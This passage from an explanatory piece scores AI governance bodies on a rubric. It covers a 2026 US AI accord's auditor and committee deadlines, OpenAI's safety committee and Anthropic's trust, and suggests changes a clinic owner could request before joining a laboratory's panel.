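The Accord column scores only what the companies have promised. Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that each company designates its own committee and that the Accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor. The companies agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

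The promise about the committees is weaker. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House as saying that each company "will aim to have" a committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A committee could therefore hold its first review a month after the company hired an auditor, with no completed audit to read and with standards the company had only just written.

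A company can do more than the Accord calls for. OpenAI's safety committee has the power to halt releases, and its chair has described two delays. It would score 2 on whether anyone must follow its decisions and at least 1 on decisions changed, but still 0 for absent groups.

Other people could reasonably score some rows differently. A sceptic might give the Accord's committees 0 on whether anyone must follow them, since a company can ignore a voluntary accord. Someone who valued the trust's right to elect most of the board might give the trust 2. Two people should score each body separately and compare their reasons, as Rost recommends for the six dimensions. If they differ by two points on a row, they have probably read the evidence differently or the body's rules are unclear. If the rules are unclear, they can ask the body to clarify them in writing.

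Small changes would raise several of the scores. Anthropic could let patient and hospital associations nominate a trustee, and the Accord's committees could publish what they find in January. The clinic's owner could ask for such changes before she joins the laboratory's panel, because the laboratory will probably have less reason to agree once it has announced her name.
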